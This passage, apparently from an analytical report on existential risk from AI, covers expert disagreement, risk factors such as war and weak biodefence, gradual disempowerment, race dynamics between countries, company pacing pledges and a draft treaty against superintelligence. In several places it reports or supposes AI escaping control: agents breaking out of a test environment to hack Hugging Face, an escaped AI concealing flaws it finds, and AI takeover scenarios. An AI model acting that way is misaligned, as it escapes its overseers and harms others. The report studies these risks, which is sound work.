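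Carlsmith was estimating the chance of existential catastrophe, so his chain has no step for extinction. Converting his 5 per cent into a figure for extinction means multiplying it by the chance that an AI that had taken power would then kill everyone. If that chance were one in two, the result would be about 2.6 per cent.

### The beliefs that divide the experts

Dividing an estimate into steps helps show where two people disagree. In *Why They Disagree*, Özgecan Koçak and colleagues similarly broke down arguments that people had made in public. They used language models to extract the reasoning behind 1,943 conclusions from interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast, and sorted the premises into facts, forecasts, causal beliefs, definitions and values. Of the 209 conclusions about existential risk, 106 were pessimistic, 87 were optimistic and the rest were neutral.

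Koçak and colleagues paired arguments from optimists with arguments from pessimists, and found that the conclusions contradicted each other in 82 per cent of pairs on existential risk, compared with 37 per cent on jobs. The two sides differed mainly over what AI will be able to do and what would happen as a result. They seldom disagreed about present facts, and differences in values played a small part.

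LeCun and Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now, but they disagree about whether future AI can be kept safe. LeCun expects progress to be gradual and new techniques to spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to gain a lasting advantage. He thinks that if an AI tries to manipulate people, their own AI assistants will block it as a spam filter blocks junk mail. Yampolskiy compares permanently safe superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He argues that it would be the most complex software ever written, would keep changing itself, and would have to run for a century or more without a serious error. He thinks people can recover from an ordinary security failure but could not recover from a failure of superintelligence.

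They therefore disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from its failures. Podcast guests are a select group, and about three-quarters of the conclusions relied on at least one unstated premise that the language models had to infer. But an earlier project that brought opposing experts together for months of structured discussion also traced the dispute mainly to forecasts and causal beliefs. The discussions produced little agreement.

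Progress in 2026 has been faster than most forecasters expected, which counts against LeCun's view that it will be gradual. In July, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. People could recover from that failure, as LeCun would predict, but Yampolskiy's argument is about far more capable systems. Recovery from a much larger failure would depend partly on the condition of the world when it happened.

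## How existing global problems could make advanced AI more dangerous

Estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe also means guessing what condition the world will be in at the time. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) offers a way to make that guess explicit through the idea of risk factors, such as great-power war.

### How a risk factor works

Ord took the idea of a risk factor from public health, where researchers sort deaths by cause, such as cancer or heart disease, but also ask how many fewer people would die if nobody smoked. He asks a similar question about war between great powers, and guesses that removing the possibility of such a war might remove as much as a tenth of all existential risk this century. He puts the total risk at about one in six, so a tenth of it would be more than one and a half percentage points, which he thinks could exceed the risk from all natural causes combined.

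An invented example shows how the calculation works. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 5 per cent in peacetime and 15 per cent during a great-power war, and the chance of such a war is 20 per cent. The total is

0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 15% = 4% + 3% = 7%

Without the possibility of war, the risk from AI would be 5 per cent rather than 7. If diplomats halved the chance of war, they would cut the risk to 6 per cent without any change to AI itself.

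This holds only if war causes the whole difference between 5 and 15 per cent. If reckless leaders tend both to start wars and to rush AI into use, preventing the war would leave those leaders in place and lower the risk by less than two percentage points. The contributions of different factors can also overlap. If the risk rises to 15 per cent only when a war coincides with weak regulation, preventing either would remove the whole increase, so adding the two benefits together would count the same reduction twice.

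Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, describe a similar category, "risk amplifiers", which includes competitive pressure, accidents, corporate indifference and failures to coordinate. These are more directly tied to AI development than war or poverty, but they have the same role in the argument because they make misuse and misalignment more likely and more severe.

### RAND's assessment of six threats

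In 2022 the US Congress ordered an assessment of the threats that could cause a global catastrophe or human extinction in the next 30 years. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues carried it out at RAND and concluded in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024) that the overall risk had been rising and would probably keep rising for the next decade.

| Threat | Likelihood | Expected change over ten years |
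|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | estimates for this century range from negligible to above 80% | growing |
| Climate change | 2°C of warming likely, more than 4°C below 1% | growing |
| Pandemics | natural ones becoming more likely, little evidence on engineered ones | growing |
| AI | deeply uncertain | growing, by an unknown amount |
| Supervolcanoes | about once in 15,000 years | steady or falling |
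| Large asteroids and comets | about once in 10 million years | steady or falling |

The growing threats all depend on human activity and are harder to estimate. Geological evidence supports the figure for supervolcanoes, which implies a chance of about 0.7 per cent per century, but Willis and colleagues found little evidence or rigorous modelling to support any figure for AI.

The first consequence of AI that Willis and colleagues list is that it amplifies nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Those problems also make AI more dangerous, because a world struggling with them is less able to supervise it. Willis and colleagues attribute the overall increase in risk partly to immature global governance and stalled human development, which have little to do with computers.

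### Nuclear weapons and AI in military decisions

A war could make AI more dangerous even if nobody used a nuclear weapon. Armies under attack have reason to use systems they haven't finished testing, and to keep using a system that is winning even if it behaves strangely. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), which draws on workshops with over 300 participants, describes how operators leave more to automated functions when an enemy jams communications and satellite navigation, and how those functions then fail in ways that nobody understands well. Competition between autonomous systems and measures to defeat them is already visible in Ukraine.

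Nuclear weapons make such failures more dangerous. Governments can count one another's missile silos from space, but they can't see what an AI system does inside a command centre. If a government promises that a person will approve every strike, its rivals have no good way to check. According to the Federation of American Scientists, beliefs about an enemy's AI may therefore matter more in a crisis than what the AI can do. For example, a general who wrongly thinks the other side can launch a strike within seconds has a reason to strike first.

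In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a computer's warning of American missiles was a false alarm. An officer in his position today might also have an AI system's analysis of the warning, and a good system might recognize the error sooner than he did. But people tend to defer to such analysis because it is fast and seems objective, and a system that had been right on thousands of ordinary days might still fail in its first real crisis. Few if any real decisions close to nuclear use have been made with AI support, so there is little or no experience to show whether officers should defer to it.

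There is fairly good evidence that military competition weakens caution, but the evidence about AI and nuclear decisions is mostly inferred from other settings. RAND's researchers also disagree about whether a nuclear war could cause extinction. The 2024 assessment says the ecological damage could, but RAND's later extinction study found no plausible way for this to happen.

### Weak defences against engineered disease

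Health services currently can't contain every new disease within days, which would make an AI that helped someone design one much more dangerous. Advances in biology could also create more biological threats to defend against.

The Federation of American Scientists finds that AI lowers the informational barriers to biological weapons, but that laboratory work remains significantly difficult in practice. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) supports the second point. In this experiment, 153 novices worked in a real laboratory, and AI made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. The result is reassuring about novices using mid-2025 models, but it is weaker evidence about trained biologists or the much stronger models of late 2026.

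Some AI models learn from genetic sequences instead of text. The Arc Institute trained one, Evo 2, on about 128,000 genomes but left out viruses that infect people, animals and plants. In *Which Future?* (2026), the physicist Michael Nielsen agrees that this made the model very poor at producing human viruses. But the institute released the model openly, and he thinks it nearly certain that others could undo the precaution with further training. Some would have good reason to, because gene therapy uses modified viruses to carry genes into patients' cells. If Nielsen is right, safety depends less on any one developer's precautions than on vaccines, ventilation and disease surveillance, which are in short supply in most countries.

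### Climate change and the electricity AI uses

Climate change has a weaker connection with AI risk because it can affect that risk only through people, not by changing an AI system's goals or abilities. Willis and colleagues expect climate change to slow economic growth and limit what people can do. Governments dealing with floods and failed harvests would have less money and attention for regulating AI, and might be more willing to put it in charge during an emergency. This is plausible, but nobody has measured it.

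AI also adds to the problem, and Chin includes environmental harm among his six catastrophic AI risks. The largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, had an estimated 946 megawatts of computing equipment in September, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (September 2026). Running all of it for a year would use about 8.3 terawatt-hours. The International Energy Agency estimated in *Energy and AI* (2025) that the world's data centres, including those not used for AI, consumed about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5 per cent of all electricity. The agency expected their use to more than double by 2030.

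Demand could grow faster than that, because the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been doubling about every nine months, and more efficient chips offset only part of the resulting increase in electricity use. Still, doubling the present share would bring it to around 3 per cent of the world's electricity. AI's energy use could make climate targets harder to meet, but it is a poor reason to expect human extinction.

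### Fragile computer systems

Banks, hospitals and power companies depend on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves that software updates and payment instructions are genuine. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December 2026, reported that each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the American government first, and have not named the algorithms or published their methods. They say that the public faces no immediate threat and that the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers are unaffected. Britain's cybersecurity agency has confirmed that the discovery is new and valid.

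This matters for premise 3, the claim that AI would have the means to do enormous harm. An AI that could forge digital signatures could pass off its own instructions as an official's, or install software that a power station's computers would accept as genuine. The announcement shows that models can find flaws in systems experts had trusted, though not that any AI can do these things. An AI that had escaped its makers' control would have no reason to report the flaws it found.

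So far the response has worked as it should, because the companies that found the weaknesses disclosed them but withheld the details. They also moved up their own deadline for adopting the newer standards to the first half of 2027. Most organizations have fewer engineers and older equipment, so they will probably take longer. Withholding the details may not protect them in the meantime. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026) that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories.

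### Inequality and weak institutions

Safety measures need someone to enforce them. The Federation of American Scientists recommends that government agencies acquire enough expertise to test companies' claims about AI instead of relying entirely on their assurances. Many agencies lack that expertise. Even in its detailed assessment of Anthropic, METR had to leave out much of its best evidence because the company redacted it.

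AI companies' plans for existential risks look weak. In summer 2025 the Future of Life Institute graded seven AI developers on how well they were preparing for these risks. Grey and Segerie report that none scored above a D and five failed, although companies were saying they would build AGI within the decade. The institute is not neutral, because it campaigns for limits on AI, but few governments could have made their own assessment.

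Inequality weakens the world's defences because a new disease or a hostile computer program can start wherever protection is poorest, and poor countries can least afford laboratories and security staff. It also separates the people who decide from the people who bear the risk. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, says that leading AI research is in the hands of seven large technology companies and a handful of others. These companies' owners stand to gain far more from success than a farmer in Malawi does, but the farmer would lose just as much if everyone died. However, a few companies are easier to regulate than thousands, so this concentration could help a government determined to act.

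### Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk

In the arguments so far, the world's problems make an AI disaster more likely or harder to stop. Some writers go further and argue that ordinary AI in troubled societies could cause an existential catastrophe without superintelligence or a sudden takeover.

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts "decisive" risks, such as a superintelligence seizing power, with "accumulative" ones. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller harms gradually weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this to climate change, in which emissions that each seem minor accumulate.

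Her illustrative scenario is set in 2040. AI has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, false images and recordings have destroyed trust in the news, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Then a cyberattack using AI shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash and riots spread. Because people no longer believe official information, governments struggle to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

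Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilizations have collapsed without humanity dying out. She answers that societies today are far more interconnected, citing how COVID-19 spread from one region and disrupted the whole world. The pandemic shows that a shock can reach almost everywhere, but not that the damage would be permanent, since supply chains and economies recovered. Her scenario is a convincing path to a global catastrophe, and the wars in it could make that catastrophe much worse, but she gives little reason to think that the survivors could never rebuild.

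The theory's main contribution is to connect existential risk with harms that many people treat as a separate subject. If Kasirzadeh is right, disinformation and insecure software are what Ord calls risk factors, and they matter partly because they reduce a society's ability to cope with the next shock.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a future in which there may be no collapse. It argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on them. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent of the economy. Companies produce what people want because people have wages to spend. Governments need workers, taxpayers and soldiers, so even a dictator has some reason to keep the population educated and reasonably content.

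If AI did people's work better and more cheaply, companies and governments would have less reason to serve people's interests. A company that insisted on human managers would lose business to one that didn't. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would have less to fear from a strike or a tax revolt. People might try to defend their position by voting, but companies could use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion. People as a whole could lose control of where society was going even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

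People could grow richer as this happened. Suppose they begin with 60 per cent of all spending and AI-run businesses with 40 per cent. If people's spending grows by 2 per cent a year and the businesses' by 20 per cent, after 20 years people spend nearly 50 per cent more, but their share of the total has fallen to 5.5 per cent. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It could become absolute disempowerment through competition for things in limited supply. If both groups spent the same fraction of their budgets on land, people could afford 60 per cent of it at the start and 5.5 per cent at the end. Further growth of this kind could eventually price people out of food and energy, which is how Kulveit and colleagues think gradual disempowerment might lead to extinction.

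The outcome depends heavily on the institutions a country has before AI arrives. Norway was already a stable democracy when it discovered oil, and its citizens still control the government and share in the revenue. In several countries with weaker institutions, oil money has helped rulers ignore the public. These cases suggest that citizens who have already secured power in other ways rely less on the government needing their labour and taxes. But oil states still need human soldiers and officials, whereas an AI-run state might not.

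Jedlička objects that Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, describes only processes that reinforce the danger. In their scenarios, societies move towards disaster with hardly any organized opposition, even though people have often resisted technologies that threatened them. This is a good criticism, since most Americans already think AI is developing too fast. Kulveit and colleagues anticipate it, and reply that the pressures on the economy, politics and culture would undermine resistance in all three. That might be true late in the process, when people had already lost much of their influence, but it is less convincing about the early years, when they would still have votes and wages.

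Resistance to AI could also be dangerous. Jedlička suggests that the expectation of superhuman AI might cause social upheaval before the technology arrived, just as a rumour can ruin a sound bank by making customers withdraw their money. If millions of people came to believe they were about to lose their livelihoods for good, the resulting conflict could distract governments from controlling AI, though it could also force them to start.

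### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considers the possibility that some future invention will be both enormously destructive and easy to make. He imagines humanity drawing inventions from an urn without knowing beforehand what they will do. Most so far have been beneficial or mixed. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large factories, but the next such discovery may not. Bostrom hypothesizes that if technology keeps advancing, it will eventually make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world becomes much better at policing individuals and settling matters between states.

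What matters most is how many people could use the invention. Suppose one use is enough to cause a catastrophe, and each person who has access has a one-in-a-million chance of using it in a given year. The chance that somebody does so is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^n

where n is the number of people with access. For a thousand people it is 0.1 per cent a year, but for a million it is 63 per cent. Nobody has to become more malicious for the danger to rise. AI could raise n by giving ordinary people the skills of an expert team.

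Some groups would use such a weapon. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) gives the example of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, whose leaders wanted to bring about the apocalypse. The cult had more than 10,000 recruits, including trained scientists, and made chemical weapons. Its attacks killed dozens of people, far fewer than its leaders had hoped. Nielsen worries that superintelligence would make such groups much more competent.

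Nobody currently knows of an invention this easy and destructive, which Nielsen calls a "recipe for ruin". In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024), he admits that belief in such recipes depends heavily on intuition. He explains that better evidence is hard to get because a recipe people can already describe in detail didn't require superintelligence to find, and anyone who knew of one would be unwise to publish it. These are fair points, but they leave a sceptic with little evidence to examine.

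### Nielsen's case against relying on alignment

Nielsen concludes that the main danger of superintelligence is the power it would provide, which matters more than who directs it, and that the debate about whether it would obey people overlooks this danger. A deep understanding of nature can serve good or bad purposes. Quantum mechanics, for example, led to both semiconductors and nuclear weapons. A superintelligence that did exactly what its user wanted would still be a disaster if the user belonged to the doomsday cult Aum Shinrikyo.

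People with good intentions can also overlook dangers in their own work. In 1954, American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb that they expected to explode with a force of 6 megatons. The force was 15 megatons because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would take no part in the reaction. Nielsen expects superintelligence to speed up the discovery of such hidden dangers, while defences would still depend on institutions that change slowly.

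Nielsen thinks that work on alignment may have made matters worse. Training with human feedback made ChatGPT polite enough to become hugely popular, and its success drew money and talent into the race to build superintelligence. Others could use the same methods to make AI obey an army or a criminal. Nielsen doesn't want misaligned machines, and he says he hopes he is wrong about this. But he sees alignment as only one part of making superintelligence safe.

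In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, Klotz (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from evolution. Horseshoe crabs have lasted over 450 million years without general intelligence, whereas humans have existed for about 300,000 years and can already destroy themselves. Klotz argues that even a well-aligned AGI would inherit this danger. The comparison is unfair because it picks some of the longest-lived groups and ignores the many unintelligent species that died out. But it illustrates Nielsen's point that an intelligent being can endanger itself without bad goals.

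Nielsen is right that obedience doesn't make a machine safe, but he goes too far in treating control as secondary. If responsible people had the most capable systems, they could use them to find and block dangerous inventions, whereas nobody could count on a misaligned system to help. His conclusion holds only if some inventions are easier to attack with than to defend against, and spread before anyone can stop them. That may be true of engineered viruses, but in computer security, defenders can use the same AI to find and repair their own weaknesses.

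### Whether resilience would be enough

Most of the dangers in this section come from what people do, such as starting wars, neglecting public health and connecting insecure machines to power grids. One could argue that governments should therefore fix these problems and leave AI development alone. Kapoor and colleagues make the most developed case for resilience, which means making society harder to damage.

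The invented example of a great-power war shows both the promise and the limits of this approach. Eliminating the chance of war would reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe from 7 to 5 per cent, which would be a great achievement, but most of the risk would remain. Better defences might reduce that too. The Federation of American Scientists uses a standard formula:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

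Stronger institutions can keep the risk from rising only if they reduce vulnerability and consequences at least as fast as more capable AI increases the threat. For example, halving both vulnerability and consequences would cut the risk to a quarter, but a fourfold increase in the threat would return it to its original level.

Fire safety is an encouraging precedent. Societies have made houses safer because nobody has invented a match that can't burn one down. In 2014 the United States spent more than $300 billion on fire safety, including better materials, alarms and inspections. Nielsen would like similar protection against disease, and notes that a high-security laboratory costs only a small multiple of ordinary property in San Francisco. But fire codes developed over generations, as people learned from many fires. If superintelligence is only a few years away, the world doesn't have that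 long to learn, and it might not survive its first mistake.

Resilience also helps more with some dangers than with others. It would work well against Kasirzadeh's scenario, which depends on a fragile society. It would work less well against a gradual handover of power to AI, because there is no shock to recover from. Kulveit and colleagues, who describe this danger, want measures that protect human influence directly, and admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. A hostile superintelligence would be harder still to defend against, because it could look for ways around any defences people had built. RAND's 2024 assessment lists ways to improve recovery from each of the other five threats it covers, but none for AI, because the possible pathways and outcomes are too uncertain.

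The Federation of American Scientists recommends resilience but adds that it "should not excuse preventable upstream risks". That seems right, and prevention and resilience also support each other. Slowing the development of the most dangerous systems would give hospitals and power companies longer to prepare, and better preparation would reduce the harm from any remaining mistakes. Many of these preparations would be worthwhile even if superintelligence never arrived, because people will still need protection from epidemics and cyberattacks.

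Some defences are dangerous in themselves. Stopping every small group that might build a catastrophic weapon could require very close surveillance, and a government with that power might use it to make itself impossible to remove. If such a tyranny were worldwide and permanent, it would be an existential catastrophe too. Nielsen hopes better technology will reduce the conflict between preventing attacks and preventing tyranny. For example, encryption could let a company check a DNA order against a list of dangerous sequences without learning what the customer is making. But he doesn't think anyone yet knows how to design surveillance that would keep the whole world safe without relying on the good character of the people in charge.

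## Why rivalry keeps the race going

Dario Amodei thinks AI carries a serious risk of catastrophe, yet his company, Anthropic, builds some of the most capable AI in the world. Elon Musk has called AI "a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization", and he runs an AI company too. Premise 4, that the world as it is will not prevent a catastrophe, needs an explanation of why people who see the danger build AI anyway. The usual explanation is that nobody can end the race by leaving it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) notes that Musk has given this reason for taking part.

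### When racing is the rational choice

Suppose two countries can each build superintelligence or hold back. Winning the race is worth 100 to a country and losing it is worth 0. If they agree to hold back, each gets 60. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. A disaster takes 100 away from each country, whoever causes it.

Suppose also that the chance of disaster is 10 per cent if one country builds and 20 per cent if both race, because competition leaves less time for safety. A country that builds alone can expect

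0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × (−100) = 80

and its rival can expect −10. If both race, each can expect

0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × (−100) = 20

The last column of the table repeats the calculation for risks of 25 and 40 per cent.

| What happens | Country's payoff, risks of 10% and 20% | Country's payoff, risks of 25% and 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 60 | 60 |
| It builds alone | 80 | 50 |
| Only its rival builds | −10 | −25 |
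| Both race | 20 | −10 |

At the lower risks, each country does better by building, whatever its rival does. It gets 80 rather than 60 if the rival holds back, and 20 rather than −10 if the rival builds. Both countries therefore build and get 20, although both would have got 60 by holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and people can end up in one even when they are well informed and sincerely worried.

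At the higher risks, a country does better by holding back than by building if its rival also holds back (60 against 50). If the rival builds, building is still less bad than holding back (−10 against −25). So a country should hold back only if it is more than 60 per cent confident that its rival will. If it fears losing more, and counts a loss as −50 instead of 0, it needs to be 79 per cent confident.

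With these values, restraint becomes the better choice when the risk for a single builder reaches 20 per cent, so someone who shared Hubinger's estimate of just over 10 per cent could still choose to race. That threshold assumes that a disaster is no worse than victory is good. For a government that thought extinction was ten times as bad as that, the threshold would fall below 4 per cent. Persuading leaders that the risk is high, or that extinction is worse than they had assumed, can therefore make restraint rational for them.

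### Tan's "suicide region"

The finance researcher David Tan (2026) is more pessimistic. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, he argues that once a race is under way, the size of the possible disaster stops mattering. He compares the first country to deploy AGI, the leader, with the one that comes second:

leader's payoff = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower's payoff = SπV − (1 − π)D

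V is the value of AGI, π is the chance that it is safe, D is the harm a disaster would do to each country, and I is the cost of building AGI. S is the follower's share of the prize, which Tan expects to be close to zero. The expected harm from a disaster, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a country compares going first with coming second.

If V = 100, I = 10, π = 0.8 and S = 0, a disaster that causes a loss of 500 gives the leader an expected payoff of −30 and the follower −100. If the loss is 1,000, the payoffs are −130 and −200. Going first is better by 70 in both cases, even though the leader expects to lose. Tan calls the range of V where this happens the "suicide region". With these values of I, π and S, it begins at V = 12.5 whatever the size of the loss. It ends at 37.5 for a loss of 100 and at 137.5 for a loss of 500, so a worse disaster makes the region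 wider.

A country that thinks its methods are safer has a further reason to hurry. If it believes its AI is ten percentage points more likely to be safe than its rival's, and it counts a disaster as a loss of 500 units, going first is worth an extra 50 units. This extra value grows with the size of the loss, so the people who fear AI most can have the strongest motive to build it.

Tan's result depends on treating the country that waits as one whose rival has already deployed AGI. He leaves out the case where both wait, even though he assumes that safety improves with time. When he analyses a nuclear standoff, he lets waiting preserve the status quo, and there the prospect of a worse disaster does deter. Much of the contrast between AI and nuclear weapons therefore comes from assuming that somebody is about to deploy AGI anyway. Tan defends this assumption as a description of a race in progress,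 but it fits the last weeks of a race better than the years before, when governments can still choose whether to have one. He notes that Abraham, Kavner and Moon, who modelled that earlier choice for RAND in 2025, found that restraint can be stable if the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of going first.

Tan derives his remedies from the equations. One is to make a developer put up a large deposit, which it would forfeit if it deployed AGI without an independent safety certificate. The deposit would have to be twice D to remove the suicide region completely. Tan concedes that nobody could pay that for a global catastrophe, though a smaller deposit would help. The other remedy is to promise the loser a share of the prize, which would have to be about 48 per cent in the example where a disaster costs 500. Inspections would calm both sides while AGI was distant, but a country that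 learned its rival was nearly finished might rush out an unsafe system, so Tan wants to combine inspections with sharing the prize.

### The triple risk

Rendall and colleagues argue, without equations, that a country that races could lose the race, provoke a war, or lose control of what it builds. The two-player game leaves out war, which makes racing look better than it is. At the lower risks, building alone is worth 80. If war were as bad as an AI disaster, a chance of about 11 per cent that the rival would start one to prevent this would be enough to make restraint the better choice.

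Rendall and colleagues are unsure how likely the United States and China are to go to war over AI. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine either nuclear power attacking the other over research that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and clear signs of an intelligence explosion might alarm a government just as much. The United States and China could already end up fighting over Taiwan, which also makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

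Supporters of a race reply that a lead improves safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States could use part of a healthy lead for extra alignment work and then negotiate from strength. Rendall and colleagues answer that this plan requires China to do nothing while it loses, and the US government to care enough about alignment to slow down while it is winning. The second condition is more doubtful, because a lead reduces the risk only if the leader uses it to work on safety. An American monopoly could also help a would-be dictator in the United States.

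They also question whether the two governments are racing at all. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI policy researcher, who concluded that people and companies linked to the United States have almost entirely constructed the story of a Chinese sprint for superintelligence. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* says the same story, in which whoever reaches AGI first wins, is common among American policymakers and think tanks. American policy has not always fit that story, since the government has allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which would be strange in a race for survival. But if both sides come to believe the story, they may behave as if the payoffs in the game were real.

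### What the companies did in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. A promise to pause regardless of what rivals do is the hardest kind to keep in either version of the game. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the whole United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months.

People inside the companies then asked the government for limits that would apply to everyone. According to IFP, an American policy institute, over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called in July for the United States to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination.

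Amodei followed in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote that two things had convinced him that AI development must slow down. AI had begun to speed up its own improvement, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worried that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He proposed three steps:

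- Companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Altman and Musk both welcomed the plan. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry should police itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that kept the companies in their current order would benefit the leader. OpenAI also says that no single lab or company should decide the pace, and that democratic governments should set the rules.

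Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Nine days later, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" because the company warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The signatories included Pinker, who thinks most doom scenarios are preposterous, and the physicist Max Tegmark, who takes them more seriously (The Next Web, *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, November 2026).

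At the end of the month Amodei gave details in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He still thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not win the AI race, the benefits are great and safe AI is possible. But he wants a legal "speed limit", a waiting period before a company can use a new model to improve its successors. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, notes that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic is adopting only 14 for now. The company is also delaying the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks.

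Häggström (2026) is scathing in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He had compared Amodei's first essay to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50. He now thinks slowing to 85 would have been more accurate. If six more generations of models separate the start of runaway self-improvement from dangerous capabilities, as he assumes, six voluntary waits of 14 days would add up to 12 weeks. Six waits of 60 to 90 days under the legal limit would add up to 12 to 18 months, close to the extra year or two that Amodei said could greatly reduce the risk. By Amodei's standard, the legal limit might be long enough, but the voluntary one is far too short. Going by the game, we would expect roughly this gap from a company that is willing to give up a little alone and much more if its rivals have to as well.

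Tan includes Amodei among the people who race because they trust themselves more than their rivals. Amodei denies that this is his strategy. He says other companies copy Anthropic's example because they compete with it for staff and customers. He admits that this works best for the leading company and that being ahead speeds up the field. Both could be right, since a company can improve its rivals' safety practices while also shortening the time they have to use them.

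Tan also predicted that a "warning shot", a disaster short of extinction, would not stop the race. The Hugging Face attack was a mild warning shot, and so far he has been about half right. The attack helped produce Amodei's proposals and a six-week delay, but the companies have kept releasing stronger models.

### What the two governments want

In September, President Trump declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" On the 29th, he and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on superintelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as covering internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Washington is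 considering giving the accord legal force, which could make it stricter.

The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* urged both governments to discuss a slower pace at their AI dialogue that month. The White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei applauded this, but he also wants the United States to keep restricting chip exports to China. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI and should not squander their advantage in computing power. That argument is in tension with Tan's model, in which a rival has the most reason to rush when it expects to be left with nothing.

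China's economic planning agency said on 3 November that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, as ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (November 2026). The same month *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, which warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Both statements are hard to reconcile with the claim that China's leaders would never discuss the subject, though neither is a promise to slow down. In the higher-risk game, a country can make a deal with a rival that shares its fears.

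### A treaty against premature superintelligence

In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be built safely and the public strongly supported building it. Scher and colleagues, who work at Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, drafted a treaty that would impose such a ban. The United States and China would lead it, and it could last for decades.

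It would limit the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Anyone could train a model with fewer than 10^22 operations. Developers would need approval and monitoring for training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, and anything larger would be illegal. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations, so training its equal in the same way would be illegal. People could keep using existing models, and specialized systems such as self-driving cars would be exempt.

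Inspectors would enforce the limits by monitoring chips, which are expensive and come from few factories. Governments would find existing chips through sales records, electricity use, intelligence and whistleblowers. No one would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a leading Nvidia chip, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performed 10^15 operations a second, they would take about two years to reach the upper limit.

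The treaty would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence. Better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year, so within three years a single chip could do the work of those 16. If this continued, inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. They think a research ban is enforceable because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and inspectors could interview them.

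Cheating is the most obvious objection. In the lower-risk game, a country that secretly breaks an agreement gets 80 instead of 60. Suppose that when inspectors catch it in time, the agreement collapses and both countries race for 20 each. With a probability d of getting caught, the cheat can expect

80 − 60d

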